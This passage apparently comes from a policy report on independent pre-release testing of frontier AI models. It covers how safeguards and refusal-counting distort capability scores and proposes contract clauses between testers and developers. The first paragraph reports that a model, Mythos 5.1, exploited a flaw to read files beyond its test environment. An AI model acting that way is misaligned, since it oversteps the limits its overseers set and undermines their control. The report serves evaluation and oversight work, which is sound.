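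A summary may not identify the tester. Anthropic wrote in its summary of Mythos 5.1's safety that an outside "partner" saw the model exploit a flaw to read files beyond its test environment. Anthropic had left AISI out of the model's pre-release testing, but a reader might assume that AISI was the partner.

The most serious mistake may be to take a low score as evidence of low capability when the model was tested with safeguards on. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed requests to write code demonstrating that a software flaw is exploitable. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of them with the ordinary safeguards and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue, a more permissive setting for approved defenders. A report that gave only the first figure would make a very capable model look almost harmless.

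Even with the outer filters off, refusals can distort a score, depending on how the tester counts them. Astra scored 63 per cent on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the expert baseline of 80 per cent. OpenAI then counted every refusal or incomplete safe answer as correct, which raised the score to 90 per cent. These figures correspond to 38 and 54 questions, so 16 answers were refusals or incomplete. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that method, Astra would score 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent, which is also above the expert baseline.

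### Clauses a tester could ask for

Testers could prevent many of these gaps by settling the seven decisions in the contract. Each clause below comes with a protection for the developer.

| Decision | Clause for the tester | Protection for the developer | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to test | The developer says in writing which requests it refuses and why, and the tester may publish the refusal | The tester leaves out any reason that would reveal a trade secret | AISI's statement that it often lacked fine-tuning access |
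| Version and timing | The developer identifies the weights and safeguards, reports later changes until an agreed date, and allows at least 20 working days | The tester keeps the version and launch date confidential until release, and logins expire automatically | The EU code; Charnock and colleagues; Hurel and colleagues |
| Depth of access | A developer that refuses an agreed method must offer an alternative | The weights stay on the developer's servers | The Chemical Weapons Convention |
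| Tasks and effort | The tester chooses the tasks and gets an agreed number of copies to run at once; the developer may not train on the questions | The developer may log account names, times and volumes, and cap the total number of queries | The EU code; AISI's request for limits on logging |
| Environment | The tester runs the tools and the network | Before the safeguards come off, the tester demonstrates live monitoring and an emergency shutdown | The Australian guidance; Anthropic's conditions for testers |
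| Publication | The tester may publish its own summary within 30 business days of reporting a finding | The developer may correct facts and remove items on an agreed list, such as working attack methods | The EU code; Charnock and colleagues |
| Consequences | The developer replies publicly to each serious finding and allows a retest | The reply appears beside the finding, and the retest covers only faults already found | *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* |

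The EU code applies the 30-day limit only to tests after release, so applying it to a test before release would be a bigger concession than it looks. For such a test, a developer would reasonably want the period to start no earlier than launch, and to last longer if a serious fault remained unfixed.

The contract could also oblige the developer to tell the tester if another government asked for a delay, unless the law forbade it.

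A tester that cannot get all seven clauses should probably insist on the right to publish which of its requests the developer refused, because that right remains useful even if the other negotiations go badly. A tester that asked for 20 days and fine-tuning access but got four days and an ordinary account could still tell readers so.
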